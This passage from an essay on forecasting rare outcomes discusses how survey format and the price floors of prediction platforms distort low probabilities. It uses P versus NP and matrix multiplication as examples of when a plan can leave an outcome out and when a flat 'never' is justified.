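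Neither figure clearly shows what the public believes. People tend to enter whole numbers in a percentage box, and someone who thinks "almost certainly not" may write 1% because it looks small. Showing people a list of rare events may likewise lower their answers. Anyone who wants a usable answer should ask in both formats, show the person any conflict between the two, and ask for comparisons, such as whether the event is more or less likely than twenty heads in a row (about one in a million). If the answers still differ by a factor of a thousand, the person has no stable estimate, so no plan should depend on their answers.

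Forecasting platforms also limit how low a forecast can go. In 2025 the website Metaculus accepted nothing below 0.1% on yes-or-no questions, so a forecaster who believed in one chance in a million had to enter a number a thousand times too high. On Kalshi, an American prediction market, most contracts traded in whole cents, so the lowest price for a contract paying $1 was 1 cent, or 1%. Traders also have little reason to correct such a price on a distant question, because someone who bets against the event puts up 99 cents to gain one and may have to wait decades for it. Readers should therefore treat a very low number on a platform as "at or below the minimum" rather than as a measured probability.

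### When a plan can leave the outcome out

Treating an outcome as excluded means spending no money or effort on it until something specific changes. Whether that is sensible depends on who is planning. A bank can ignore the chance of a proof of P ≠ NP, since its codes already rely on certain problems being hard and the proof would not change what it does. It has more reason to think about P = NP, because a practical algorithm for every problem in NP would break those codes. Aaronson's 96% leaves 4% for P = NP, though Fortnow points out that P could equal NP with an algorithm too slow to use. A student about to spend five years on P versus NP might reasonably care about a 10% chance that an AI company solves it first.

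A sceptic who had taken all six steps might write:

> I give a 14% chance that by the end of 2060 Lean will have accepted a proof, by people or machines, of what the panel agrees is a correct statement of P ≠ NP. I give a 45% chance that nobody will ever prove it. I chose these numbers because no known method comes close. If somebody shows by the end of 2030 that SAT has no quadratic algorithm, I will raise the 14% to about 40%. Otherwise I will lower it to about 10%. Until then I will plan my teaching as if the question stays open.

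This forecast is longer than "not in my lifetime", but an opponent can dispute any part of it, and everyone will know in 2030 whether the sceptic has to revise it.

### When a flat "never" is right

Some forecasts need none of this. A flat "never" is right when a sound proof or a well-tested law rules out the event exactly as the forecaster has defined it. For example, nobody will ever write a program that solves the halting problem. "Never" is also harmless shorthand in conversation when the remaining probability is too small to affect any decision the speaker or listener faces.

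People can be right to expect "never" before they have a proof, as the Paris Academy was about trisecting angles. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) cites David Richeson's point that for a long time mathematicians had no idea what such a proof would be like. At that stage the right forecast was a very high probability of "not ever". Once there was a proof, the forecast could be simply "never". Gasarch had a similar experience with matrix multiplication in 2026. If a few weeks had passed without an improvement on the exponent of 2.25, he would have begun to suspect that none was possible, but it had not occurred to him that anyone would prove this. Progress in AI can evidently establish permanent limits as well as remove supposed ones.

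Someone who answers a negative forecast with "never say never" may have a good point that they have not yet made. Four questions can bring it out:

- Which part of the case for "never" do you expect to fail?
- How likely is the outcome, and by what date?
- What would you expect to see first, and what would make you think the outcome less likely?
- What should anybody do differently because of your answer?

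The reader who objected to Fortnow had already answered the first by saying that AI may compress centuries of research into months. For matrix multiplication, a good answer would have to name something that OpenAI's theorem does not cover. The theorem covers methods that add and multiply numbers, so a critic could propose a computer that works another way. People could then discuss whether anyone can build it.
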